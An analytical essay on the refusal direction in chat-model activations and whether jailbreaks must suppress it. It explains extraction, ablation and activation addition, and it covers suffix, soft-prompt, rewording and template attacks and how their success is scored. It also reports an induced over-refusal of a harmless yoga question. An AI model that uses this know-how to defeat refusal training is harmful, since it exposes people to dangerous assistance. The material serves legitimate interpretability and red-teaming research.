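# Is lowering the refusal direction necessary for jailbreaking a language model?

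## The refusal direction, and how attacks on refusal are built and scored

Companies train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, which the models mostly do with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model itself, that gets the model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks put the request in a story or argue for it politely. Others append a string of characters that a program found by search and that is meaningless to a human reader.

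In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in the internal activations of each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, that controls refusal. Removing this refusal direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Many successful jailbreaks also weaken the signal along this direction, but that doesn't show that a jailbreak has to. The weakening could cause an attack to succeed, or it could merely accompany the actual cause.

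### The residual stream and the end of the prompt

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector of numbers for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and the running total is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) writes one step as

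x(i, l+1) = x(i, l) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where x(i, l) is the vector at token position i after layer l, a is the output of the attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and m is the output of the multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. The sum starts from the token's own input vector. In a large model the vector can have tens of thousands of entries. Since everything enters by addition, a researcher can subtract one component from the total at any layer and let the model carry on from there.

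The word "embedding" has two meanings in this literature. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) it means the input vectors, which the model looks up before the first layer. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) places the refusal signal in the "residual stream embedding space", meaning the hidden activations further up the model. Elhage and colleagues remarked on the loose usage in 2021 and preferred "residual stream" partly for that reason. Input vectors and hidden activations are quite different places to attack, because an attacker who edits hidden activations can set the refusal signal to any value directly, while one who edits input vectors has to find an input that produces that value when the model runs normally.

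Before a chat model processes a request, software wraps it in a chat template, which puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues search for the refusal direction only among the template tokens that follow the request. In these models, a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only activations from the end of the request onward can reflect the whole request. The last position is also where the model computes the first token of its answer. Counted from the end, these template tokens sit at the same offsets however long the request is, so activations can be averaged across many prompts at matching positions. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses this property in a different family of models. An attacker's extra text goes inside the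 user's turn, before the closing template tokens, so activations at those tokens include the effect of the attack.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sent models harmful requests without these template tokens. Refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-Chat 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-Instruct 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-Instruct 8B. All three models still refused more often than not, so the template tokens cannot be the only place where refusal arises. Zhao and colleagues also found that activations cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the request, but mainly by whether the model refuses it at the last token of the whole prompt. A direction taken a few tokens too early may therefore track harmfulness more than refusal.

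### From two averages to one direction

The extraction method is short. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, stored the activations, and took the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

u = r / ‖r‖

Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, and the unit vector u is the refusal direction. The unscaled r also matters because its length is the distance between the two averages.

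Each combination of layer and template position gives its own r, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested them on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the vector whose removal reduced refusal most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless ones. To save time, they estimated refusal from the odds that the answer would begin with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" of "I cannot", instead of generating full answers.

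Arditi and colleagues also excluded the last fifth of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may represent little more than the word "I", and removing it would stop the model from printing that word without affecting whatever causes the refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) still derives directions from data using the difference in means at the last prompt token, but it gives the name of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction to a vector built from the output vocabulary. That vector is the average output weights of words that open refusals minus those of words that open compliant answers. It is close to what the original procedure was meant to exclude, so a result about this vector need not hold for the original refusal direction, or the reverse.

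The best vector came from the last token position in 9 of the 13 models, from the second-to-last in Gemma 2B, and from the fifth-to-last in Yi 6B and both Llama-3 models. The best layer varied more, from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. So a model's "refusal direction" is the result of a search that involves some judgement calls. Arditi and colleagues say the method is probably not optimal, and the search returns only the single best vector, without showing whether others would work about as well.

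It is also unclear what the direction represents. The two averages compare harmful requests with harmless ones, but the name suggests a comparison of refused requests with answered ones. On ordinary prompts, the harmful requests are nearly always the refused ones, so the averages cannot show which difference the direction captures. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 blog post in which the same group first announced the result, calls the name a convenience and allows that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger", or no concept a human could name.

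### Projection, cosine similarity and the two interventions

Two measures of how strongly an activation x expresses the direction appear in the literature, and two standard ways of intervening on it:

- Projection: u · x, the dot product, which is how far x extends along u.
- Cosine similarity: (u · x) / ‖x‖, the projection divided by the length of x.
- Directional ablation: x′ = x − (u · x) u, at every layer and every token position.
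- Activation addition: x′ = x + r, at every token position but only at the layer that r came from.

As a three-dimensional example, suppose the harmful mean is (4, 3, 0) and the harmless mean is (1, −1, 0). Then r = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Activation | Length | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Harmless mean (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | −0.2 | −0.14 |
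| Harmful mean after ablation (1.12, −0.84, 0) | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer activation (4, 3, 12) | 13 | 4.8 | 0.37 |

Ablation subtracts 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.88, 3.84, 0) from the harmful mean and leaves (1.12, −0.84, 0). Ablating the harmless mean gives the same point, because the two means differ only along r. Addition moves the harmless mean (1, −1, 0) to the harmful mean (4, 3, 0).

Ablation sets the projection to zero, but the harmless mean has a projection of −0.2, so an ablated harmful request still differs slightly from a typical harmless one. The gap is trivial in this example but may not be in a real model. Yu and colleagues saw performance drop significantly in early small-scale tests when they simply set the component to zero. Their version therefore replaces the component with the average harmless value, which here would turn (1.12, −0.84, 0) into (1, −1, 0). Using the value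 typical of the same harmful requests without an attack instead is called restoration. It undoes whatever an attack did to the projection and leaves the attack's other changes to the activation in place.

The April 2024 blog post uses a variant of addition that sets the projection on harmless prompts to the harmful average instead of adding r. The two methods give the same result for the harmless mean, but not for an activation whose projection is already 4.8. Setting the value leaves that activation unchanged, while adding r raises its projection to 9.8, well beyond that of a typical harmful request.

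In the last row of the table, the activation (4, 3, 12) has the same projection onto the refusal direction u as (4, 3, 0), but its cosine similarity is 0.37 instead of 0.96 because it has a large component orthogonal to u. An attack that adds large orthogonal components to the residual stream could therefore lower the cosine similarity without removing any of the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues plot cosine similarity to show the effect of an adversarial suffix, while ablation, addition and restoration all act on the projection.

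Cosine similarity is still informative because transformer layers rescale the activation before using it, a step that Elhage and colleagues leave out of their simplified account. If the activation gets longer while its projection onto the refusal direction stays the same, the refusal component is smaller relative to the rest after rescaling, and the signal is in that sense diluted. If a paper reports only the cosine, readers can't tell whether the signal was diluted or removed.

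### Attacks made of text and attacks made of vectors

A discrete attack consists of ordinary tokens. Zhao and colleagues use three such attacks: suffixes that a program optimises until the model accepts the request, persuasive rewordings, and ready-made prompt templates with a slot for the request. Yu and colleagues add one in which a second language model keeps revising the request until a version succeeds. Searching over tokens is awkward because the vocabulary is a fixed list, so the search can't move a little way from one token towards another. However, the finished attack is text that anyone can type into any chat model, although it may not work on models other than the one it was made for.

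In a soft prompt attack, the attacker leaves the model's weights alone and freely chooses the input vectors, which need not match any token in the vocabulary. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the advantage over token search, which is that the attacker can adjust all the vectors at once in a continuous space instead of exchanging one token at a time. However, the attacker needs access to the model itself, because a commercial interface accepts text. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the same freedom for defence. It nudges a prompt's input vectors until the model's output becomes less harmful. In every case the nudged vectors still lie nearest to the original tokens, so the model's behaviour can change without any visible change of wording. Every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt, but a soft prompt may not match any text. A soft prompt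 that jailbreaks a model therefore shows that some input vectors can do so, but not whether any text can.

Attacks that use gradients to search over tokens or vectors usually have the same objective, which is to make the model likely to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". A model writes one token at a time and conditions each on what it has already written, so an agreeable start tends to lead to an agreeable continuation. Yu and colleagues define the adversary's aim as making a compliant answer more likely than a refusal. Neither objective includes the refusal direction. If a suffix built this way lowers the projection onto that direction, it does so as a by-product of making "Sure" more likely, and the attack would score just as well if the projection had not changed.

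### Two scores and three outcomes

An answer can also open agreeably without giving harmful help, so attacks need to be scored with care. The simpler method is to search answers for refusal phrases, which requires only string comparison. The refusal-phrase score of an attack is the share of answers that contain none of the phrases. Arditi and colleagues look for 12 phrases anywhere in the text. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases for its primary metric, on about 215,000 answers. The alternative is the harm-judge score, the share of answers that a classifier or another language model labels as harmful help after assessing their content. Arditi and colleagues use Llama Guard 2, a model from Meta fine-tuned to detect harmful content, and Yu and colleagues use the classifier of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

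The two scores differ because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful help. Arditi and colleagues give examples from models with the refusal direction removed. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B produced an offer to help followed by an explanation of why the Earth is round. Asked how to make a bomb, Gemma 7B produced what reads like a recipe for a bath bomb. Phrase matching counts both answers as successful attacks, while the judge counts them as safe. Phrase matching can also miss harmful help. For example, Qwen 72B opened one answer with "I cannot" and then outlined what it had declined to provide.

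An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the scoring method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests each. Averaged across all attacks and models, the success rate was 68.3% by phrase matching and 26.8% by a judge that scored the answers for refusal, specificity and convincingness. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, the figures were 96.0% and 2.7%, which ranked this type of attack first by phrase matching and last by the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final answers from one model, they found that 31 were translations of the request back into English, because the model had treated the prompt as a translation task.

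They also sent Llama-2 7B each request 100 times without any attack. Every request drew at least one answer without a refusal phrase, so the refusal-phrase score was 100%. The success rate was 50% according to the judge and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Incoherent text accounted for some of the difference. The judge's score is not always lower, though. For persuasive rewordings on Vicuna 7B, the judge counted all 50 requests as successes while phrase matching counted 46, presumably because some answers apologised and complied. These results come from three small models and a judge that nobody has validated in this setting, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the gap.

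Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, which may explain why so many apparent successes don't give useful answers to harmful requests. One human-labelled collection in Mu (2026), *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, contains 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave under eight attacks. None is an explicit refusal, but the human labels count only 73 as successful jailbreaks. The other 257 were neither refusals nor harmful help. The collection concentrates on ambiguous cases, so the proportion is weak evidence about attacks in general, but a phrase list that detected refusals perfectly would have scored all 330 as successes.

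Harm judges also make mistakes. On those 330 answers, the judge from JailbreakBench, another widely used benchmark, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it marked as successes were failures according to those labels. The best of the six evaluators Mu tested, which breaks the request into sub-questions and scores each one, wrongly marked 3.9% of the failures as successes. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) notes that a judge may miss harmful help that is incomplete or avoids explicit wording, and may flag a safe answer because it is complicated. To get clean examples for computing its own directions, that study kept only the answers on which a phrase list and two judge models agreed. Judge errors also make success rates from different papers hard to compare, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark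 v1.0* (2026) notes, and it reports that its own evaluator's error rate is still above target.

Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful help make experiments on the refusal direction especially hard to interpret. If a researcher restores the projection on an attacked prompt and the harm-judge score falls, the model may have gone back to refusing or may have started to ramble, and the score is the same in both cases. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore labels every answer as refusal, harmful compliance or other, and reports changes in harmful compliance and in refusal separately.

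## What it means for a direction to be necessary, sufficient or a usable target

Arditi and colleagues describe the refusal direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". If a model needs the direction in order to refuse, then lowering it is sufficient for a jailbreak. Lowering it is also necessary if the direction is enough to make a model refuse, because the model would otherwise still refuse.

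| Claim about refusal | Stated as a rule | Matching claim about jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| The direction is necessary for refusal | If the projection is low, the model doesn't refuse | Lowering the projection is sufficient for a jailbreak |
| The direction is sufficient for refusal | If the projection is high, the model refuses | Lowering the projection is necessary for a jailbreak |

The finding that removing the direction stops refusal supports the claim that lowering it is sufficient for a jailbreak. Lowering it is necessary only if a model always refuses when the projection onto the direction is high.

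### The ablation and addition experiments

To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, Arditi and colleagues gave each of their 13 models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, once normally and once under directional ablation. The models normally refused nearly all of the requests, but under ablation they refused far fewer and gave harmful answers. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

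With 100 requests, that makes 15 safe answers under ablation and only one with a refusal phrase, so at least 14 answers neither refused nor gave harmful help. Ablation may not have caused all of them. When the same researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 243 examples of harmful answers, none of its answers contained a refusal phrase, but the judge still rated 8% of them safe. Some requests may not lead to harmful answers even in a model that never refuses.

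The effect of ablation also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Arditi and colleagues edited the models' weights in a way that is mathematically equivalent to ablation, then tested the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench. Llama-2 7B gave harmful help on 79.9% of them without a system prompt and 22.6% with its default one, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. For Llama-2 70B, the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%.

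The wording of that system prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 7B still scored 75.5% with it, compared with 79.2% with its own. Across 12 different system prompts, Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, while Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3. Lowering the direction was about equally effective in Qwen whatever the system prompt, but it was often not enough in Llama-2. The scores count only responses that gave harmful help, so we can't tell from them whether Llama-2 refused by some other route or gave evasive answers.

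Arditi and colleagues tested sufficiency on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. When they applied activation addition, models that normally answered such instructions refused them. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The effect of adding the direction varied in strength between models. The researchers measured the log-odds that an answer would start with a refusal token, using the 32 harmless instructions that had helped to select the direction. With the direction added, the average log-odds were 7.68 for Llama-3 8B, which corresponds to a probability above 99.9%, and 0.126 for Llama-3 70B, or about 53%.

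The search for the direction kept only vectors for which this average was above zero. The 100 Alpaca instructions were new, so they are a fair test of the chosen vector. However, the search would have rejected a direction that a model needs for refusal but that can't produce refusal by itself. The experiments therefore can't show that the two properties normally occur together.

### Where the pairing breaks down

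The table treats "doesn't refuse" and "gives harmful help" as the same outcome. The claim that lowering the projection is sufficient for a jailbreak depends on every non-refusal being harmful help, and the 14 or more harmless non-refusals from Llama-3 8B are counterexamples. The claim that lowering it is necessary depends only on a model not refusing when it gives harmful help. This is nearly always true, though there are rare exceptions, such as the Qwen 72B answer that opened with "I cannot" and then complied.

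The claim that lowering is necessary has a different problem. The claim comes from contraposition, which turns "if the projection is high, the model refuses" into "if the model doesn't refuse, the projection isn't high". This step is valid for plain conditionals. If the model refuses every high-projection prompt in some collection, then none of the prompts it answers in that collection has a high projection.

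An intervention experiment instead supports a counterfactual about what the model would have done if the projection had been higher and nothing else had changed. Contraposition can fail for counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals gives an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Olga went to a party hoping to see Boris, who had stayed at home to avoid her, and each always knows where the other is. If Boris had gone, Olga would have gone. But the contrapositive, that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone, is false because he stayed away to avoid her.

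The same can happen in a model. Suppose it refuses whenever p − q is greater than 2, where p is the projection and q is another signal that rises when a prompt makes a request look legitimate.

| Case | p | q | p − q | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, p ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Harmless request, 5 added to p | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
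| Harmful request with an attack that raises q | 5 | 4 | 1 | Answers |

This model would pass both the ablation test and the addition test, which would show that p is necessary and sufficient for refusal on ordinary prompts. But an attack can still jailbreak the model through q while leaving p at 5.

Counterfactuals take background conditions for granted. When we say that a match would have lit if someone had struck it, we assume that there was oxygen in the room. Likewise, a high projection may cause refusal on an ordinary prompt but not on one that contains an attack. Arditi and colleagues have some evidence that the effect of the refusal signal depends on background conditions. They compared four chat models with the corresponding base models, which have not yet had the training that teaches them to follow instructions and refuse. On harmful requests, the base models' activations align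 with the refusal direction about as strongly as the chat models' do, but the base models don't refuse. The signal therefore leads to refusal only in combination with something that later training adds. Only experiments can show whether an attack can disable this addition.

Some philosophers reject Lewis's counterexample. On their strict analysis, a counterfactual covers every relevant possibility, so contraposition is valid and only seems to fail when people change which possibilities they consider relevant partway through. Even on this view, the addition test doesn't show that a jailbreak must lower the projection, because "If the projection is high, the model refuses" would have to hold for prompts that contain attacks, and the test used none. On either view, researchers have to measure the projection during actual jailbreaks.

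### Strict and typical necessity

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an experimenter makes 200 jailbreak attempts, records whether the projection onto the refusal direction was low or high in each, and has a judge mark each answer.

| | Succeeds | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low projection | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| High projection | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Total | 42 | 158 | 200 |

Of the 42 successful jailbreaks, 40 (95%) had a low projection. A low projection is therefore typical of successful jailbreaks in this sample, but it is not strictly necessary, because two attempts succeeded without it. It is also far from sufficient, because only 40% of the low-projection attempts succeeded. Someone who looked only at successful attacks would miss the 60 attempts that lowered the projection and still failed.

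The 95% also means little without the row for high projections. If 190 of the attempts had a low projection and 10 a high one, and 20% of each group succeeded, there would be 38 low-projection successes and 2 high-projection ones. Low-projection attempts would again make up 95% of the successes, even though the projection made no difference. The gap in the table above between a 40% success rate at low projections and a 2% rate at high ones is the evidence that the projection matters. This gap doesn't prove that the low projection caused the successes, since attacks that lower it may also have other effects. Restoration experiments address that problem.

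The two exceptions need checking by hand. A judge with the same error rate as the best one Mu tested would mark about four of every 100 failed attempts as successes, so both exceptions could easily be judging errors. The result also depends on where the experimenter draws the line between low and high, and moving it up slightly might put both exceptions in the low group.

Even if the high-projection group had contained no successes, strict necessity would still be unproven. With a true success rate of 3%, 100 independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. More importantly, the attempts are not a random sample of everything an attacker could try. The 95% figure describes only the attacks that somebody chose to include, and an attacker who knows that defenders watch the projection has a reason to look for others. One genuine, repeatable exception is enough to refute strict necessity.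 *HARC* (2026) reports a possible exception, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request and can succeed even though the rewritten prompt activates the refusal direction.

Which kind of necessity matters depends on the purpose. Typical necessity may be enough to explain how common attacks work. Guaranteeing safety by keeping the projection high requires strict necessity, even for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

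### How low, and where

"Lowering" the projection can mean that it ends up low or that it drops. In the three-dimensional example used earlier, the average projection was 4.8 for harmful requests and −0.2 for harmless ones. If a successful attack takes an unusually blatant request from 8 to 5, the projection drops a lot but stays above the harmful average. This would be an exception to the claim that successful jailbreaks have a low projection. If another request starts at 2 and stays at 2 when an attack succeeds, its projection is fairly low but has not dropped, which would be an exception to the claim that successful jailbreaks lower the projection. Measuring a drop requires running the same request without the attack, whereas judging a level requires a reference value, such as the harmless average.

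Researchers take the refusal direction from one layer and one token position, but they ablate it at every layer and token position. So the ablation experiment supports the claim that a low projection everywhere is enough to stop refusal. It doesn't show that a low projection in one layer, at the last token of the prompt, would be enough, because later layers could write the signal back into the residual stream.

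Activation addition acts on a single layer but at every position. Even if contraposition were valid here, it would only show that when a model answers, the projection is not high at every position in that layer. An ordinary harmful prompt that the model refuses probably meets this condition too, because activations at tokens before the harmful words can't reflect those words. The addition test therefore barely constrains the projection at the last token, where researchers usually measure it.

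Attack designers must also choose where to suppress the direction. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) compares objectives that range from suppressing it in a single activation to suppressing it throughout the model's processing of the prompt. The signal can also return after the prompt ends. *HARC* finds that in some successful attacks, refusal activation is strong while the model is writing its answer, but comes too late to make it refuse. Saying that a jailbreak "lowers the refusal direction" is therefore incomplete without a layer, a position and a comparison value.

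### What a usable optimisation target requires

Given the ablation results, an obvious idea for an attack is to search for an input that lowers the projection. This will work only if the projection is a usable optimisation target, which requires two things:

- Reach: the attacker can find an input that brings the projection on a harmful request down to the desired value.
- Effect: when an input produces that value, the model responds as it does when a researcher produces it by editing the activations.

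Neither condition follows from the editing experiments. An edit leaves the request unchanged and directly changes only one component of the activations, though that change can affect later processing. A change to the input passes through every layer and may alter many parts of the model's processing.

In the two-signal model above, setting p to 1 by hand gives p − q = 1, and the model answers. Suppose an attacker instead finds a rewording that brings p down to 1 but also makes the request look less legitimate, so that q falls to −4. Then p − q = 5, and the model refuses even though p has reached the target value. An even simpler way to lower the projection is to turn the harmful request into a harmless one. This fully satisfies an objective that contains only the projection, but the model's answer is useless to the attacker.

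The same problem would exist if a low projection were strictly necessary for a jailbreak. Every successful input would then have a low projection, but a search for low projections could still return mostly inputs that fail. The 40% success rate in the table of 200 attempts would not apply to such a search, because those attempts presumably came from attacks that had another aim and lowered the projection as a by-product. Inputs chosen only for their low projection may have little else in common with them.

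Two edits of the same direction can have different effects. Arditi said that in informal trials, subtracting the vector at particular layers had not consistently stopped refusal while keeping the answers coherent, whereas ablation had. But a later systematic comparison by Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting r at its own layer stopped refusal about as well as ablation did. In Llama-3 8B, refusal phrases appeared in 1% of answers with either edit, and the judge rated 16% of answers safe after subtraction and 15% after ablation.

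Subtraction had larger side effects than ablation. On harmless text that Llama-3 8B had written itself, the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. This is probably because subtraction moves every activation by the same amount. In the three-dimensional example, it moves the harmful average from 4.8 to −0.2, which is the harmless average, but it also moves the harmless average to −5.2, far from anything the model normally produces. So the damage from lowering the same direction depends on how the researcher lowers it.

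In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that an activation edited by adding a vector almost surely doesn't exactly match the activation any text prompt produces. The vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and each produces a single point in a continuous space of activations. Adding a vector moves one of these points, and an exact match requires it to land on another. The squared distance between the moved point and any other is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case.

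The proof covers difference-in-means vectors such as r. If someone picks a vector to make the activations match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

This is weaker evidence against the projection as a target than it first seems, because an attacker doesn't need an exact match in every dimension. The attacker only needs the projection, a single number, to fall within a certain range, and text can put it there, as harmless requests regularly do. It is harder to do this while keeping the request harmful and the model able to answer it. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches for future work, and their counting argument doesn't extend to soft prompts, whose vectors can vary continuously.

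The experiments used three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and ten harmful requests. An algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one token at a time, worked on normal activations but found no match for edited ones. When it chose the nearest tokens instead, it usually recovered the original request, which the model refused as before. The edited activations were still closer to those of the original request than to those of any other text the algorithm tried, though it considered only prompts of the same length.

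They also placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With 32 or more, the attack began to get past refusal in Llama-3.2 1B, but the activations were further from the edited activations than they were with no examples. An input and an edit can therefore produce the same outcome through different internal changes. But this doesn't show that the projection onto the refusal direction stayed high, because the measured distance counts every dimension and a long prefix may increase it for reasons unrelated to refusal.

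The two kinds of attack differ more clearly on a larger model. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3 8B given adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks on its activations so that it learns to resist them. Forcing an agreeable first word succeeded 92.8% of the time on the ordinary model and 0% on the trained one. Editing the activations succeeded 99% of the time on the ordinary model and 91% on the trained one, so the two models would seem about equally vulnerable from the editing results alone. These are refusal-phrase scores, and the failure of one simple attack doesn't mean that every input would fail.

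Ordinary prompting differs from editing in a similar way. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how instructions in a prompt change a model's activations and finds that popular editing methods don't reproduce the pattern. Activation addition applies the same vector with the same strength at every token, while the effect of a prompt varies from token to token. Edits with a separate strength for each token worked better, although prompting remained stronger for complicated instructions. The study covers instructions in general, not jailbreaks, but it gives a reason to expect that the same average shift could have different effects depending on what produces it.

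Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, tested the connection directly by searching for text suffixes that reproduce the activations an edit would have produced. In Gemma-2 2B, an edit that makes the model answer in German succeeded on 90% of 30 prompts, and the suffixes meant to reproduce its effect succeeded on 86.7%.

Akar optimised suffixes to match the activations produced by an edit that subtracts the refusal vector. On 22 harmful requests, the edit removed refusal phrases from 18 answers and the suffixes removed them from 20. However, the HarmBench classifier judged 11 answers harmful with the edit and only 6 with the suffixes. With so few requests the exact ratio is uncertain, and Akar matched whole activations in several layers, which is harder than matching only the projection onto the refusal direction. The edit itself produced harmful answers to only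 half the requests, so even suffixes that matched it perfectly would have been an unreliable jailbreak.

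## Evidence that successful text attacks lower the refusal direction

Researchers can test the effect of lowering the refusal direction by editing a model's activations, but a text jailbreak might work some other way. To check, they compare the model's activations on the same harmful requests with and without the attack.

### One suffix on one model

Arditi and colleagues studied a single adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused and ran each one as written, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the effect of adding text. At the last token of the prompt, the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of 128 harmless requests.

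Arditi and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model behind this drop. The residual stream is a running sum of the outputs of the model's components, so projecting a component's output onto the refusal direction gives that component's contribution. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head draws information from earlier tokens in its own pattern. They picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests, and found that the adversarial suffix sharply reduced these contributions. Without the suffix, these heads draw mainly on the tokens of the request, which include the harmful words. Adding the suffix shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

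The heads' contributions are projections onto the refusal direction, so at least part of the refusal signal was missing and not just diluted. The shift in attention may not have caused the drop, since the researchers only observed the two together. The suffix may also be unusual because it worked on many different requests, and Arditi and colleagues list their reliance on one model and one suffix as a limitation.

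Their result differs from an earlier one by Andy Zou and colleagues (2023), who found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, because a suffix could then lower the refusal direction without changing the harmfulness direction. In that case, a result about "the harmful direction" in one paper can't substitute for a result about the refusal direction in another.

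### More attacks and more models

Yu and colleagues tested four attacks on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. GCG searches for a suffix using gradients, PAIR has a second language model keep revising the request, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The fourth attack is a fixed set of templates written by people. For each attack, they kept the prompts that succeeded according to the HarmBench classifier and calculated the average shift at each layer:

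s = (mean activation with the attack) − (mean activation without it)

They then took the cosine similarity between s and −r, the negative of the difference-in-means vector. A positive value means the attack lowers the projection onto r on average. For all four attacks in all three models, the similarity was well above that for a random direction. They made the random direction by splitting the harmful and harmless prompts into two arbitrary groups and subtracting one group's average from the other's. The similarity appeared in every layer except the earliest ones.

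This cosine describes the direction of the shift, not the activation itself, so it doesn't show how far the projection fell. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the harmful mean is (4, 3, 0), with a projection of 4.8. Suppose an attack moves it to (1, −1, 12). The shift is (−3, −4, 12), and its cosine similarity with −r is 5/13, or about 0.38, even though the projection falls to the harmless average of −0.2. An attack that moves the mean to (3.4, 2.2, 0) has a cosine of 1 but lowers the projection only to 3.8.

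Yu and colleagues also plot the activations in two dimensions, and attacked prompts move towards the harmless ones. They chose the two axes to capture the main variation among plain harmful and harmless prompts, so a large change in some other dimension wouldn't show up in the plot. Because s is an average, some individual attacks could also have succeeded without lowering the projection.

The way they selected prompts has another problem. Their rule requires that the attacked version of a request succeed, but not that the model refuse the plain version. In a separate evaluation of the same models, Llama-3 8B gave harmful help on 10.4% of plain requests, Gemma 7B on 28.7% and Mistral 7B on 41.1%. So some of the "successful attacks" were probably on requests the model would have answered anyway. In that evaluation, AutoDAN succeeded on only 2.07% of requests to Llama-3 8B, so the average shift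 for that pairing may come from just a few prompts.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured how six attacks changed the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction, averaged over all layers. Four of the attacks were the same ones Yu and colleagues used. The other two were persuasive rewordings and an attack that disguises a request by reordering its words. Every attack reduced the similarity in most cases, by up to 83%.

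An 83% reduction is hard to interpret without knowing the level for harmless requests. In the three-dimensional example, it would lower the cosine similarity of the harmful mean from 0.96 to 0.16, still above the harmless value of −0.14. Averaging over layers also mixes layers where the model has not yet formed a refusal signal with layers where the signal matters most.

Coalson and Hong conclude that the attacks succeed by suppressing this shared signal. But they don't say they measured only successful attacks, and several of the attacks mostly failed. Persuasive rewordings succeeded at most 7.5% of the time on each of the five models they tested without extra defences. AutoDAN succeeded on 89.5% of requests to Gemma-2 2B but on none to Llama-3 8B. So the cosine similarity probably fell in many cases where the model still refused.

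### Comparing successes with failures

None of these three studies compares successful attacks with failed ones. Yu and colleagues kept only the successes, Arditi and colleagues chose a suffix they knew was effective, and Coalson and Hong averaged over successes and failures together. That comparison would help show whether the drop matters or is a side effect of wrapping a request in unusual text.

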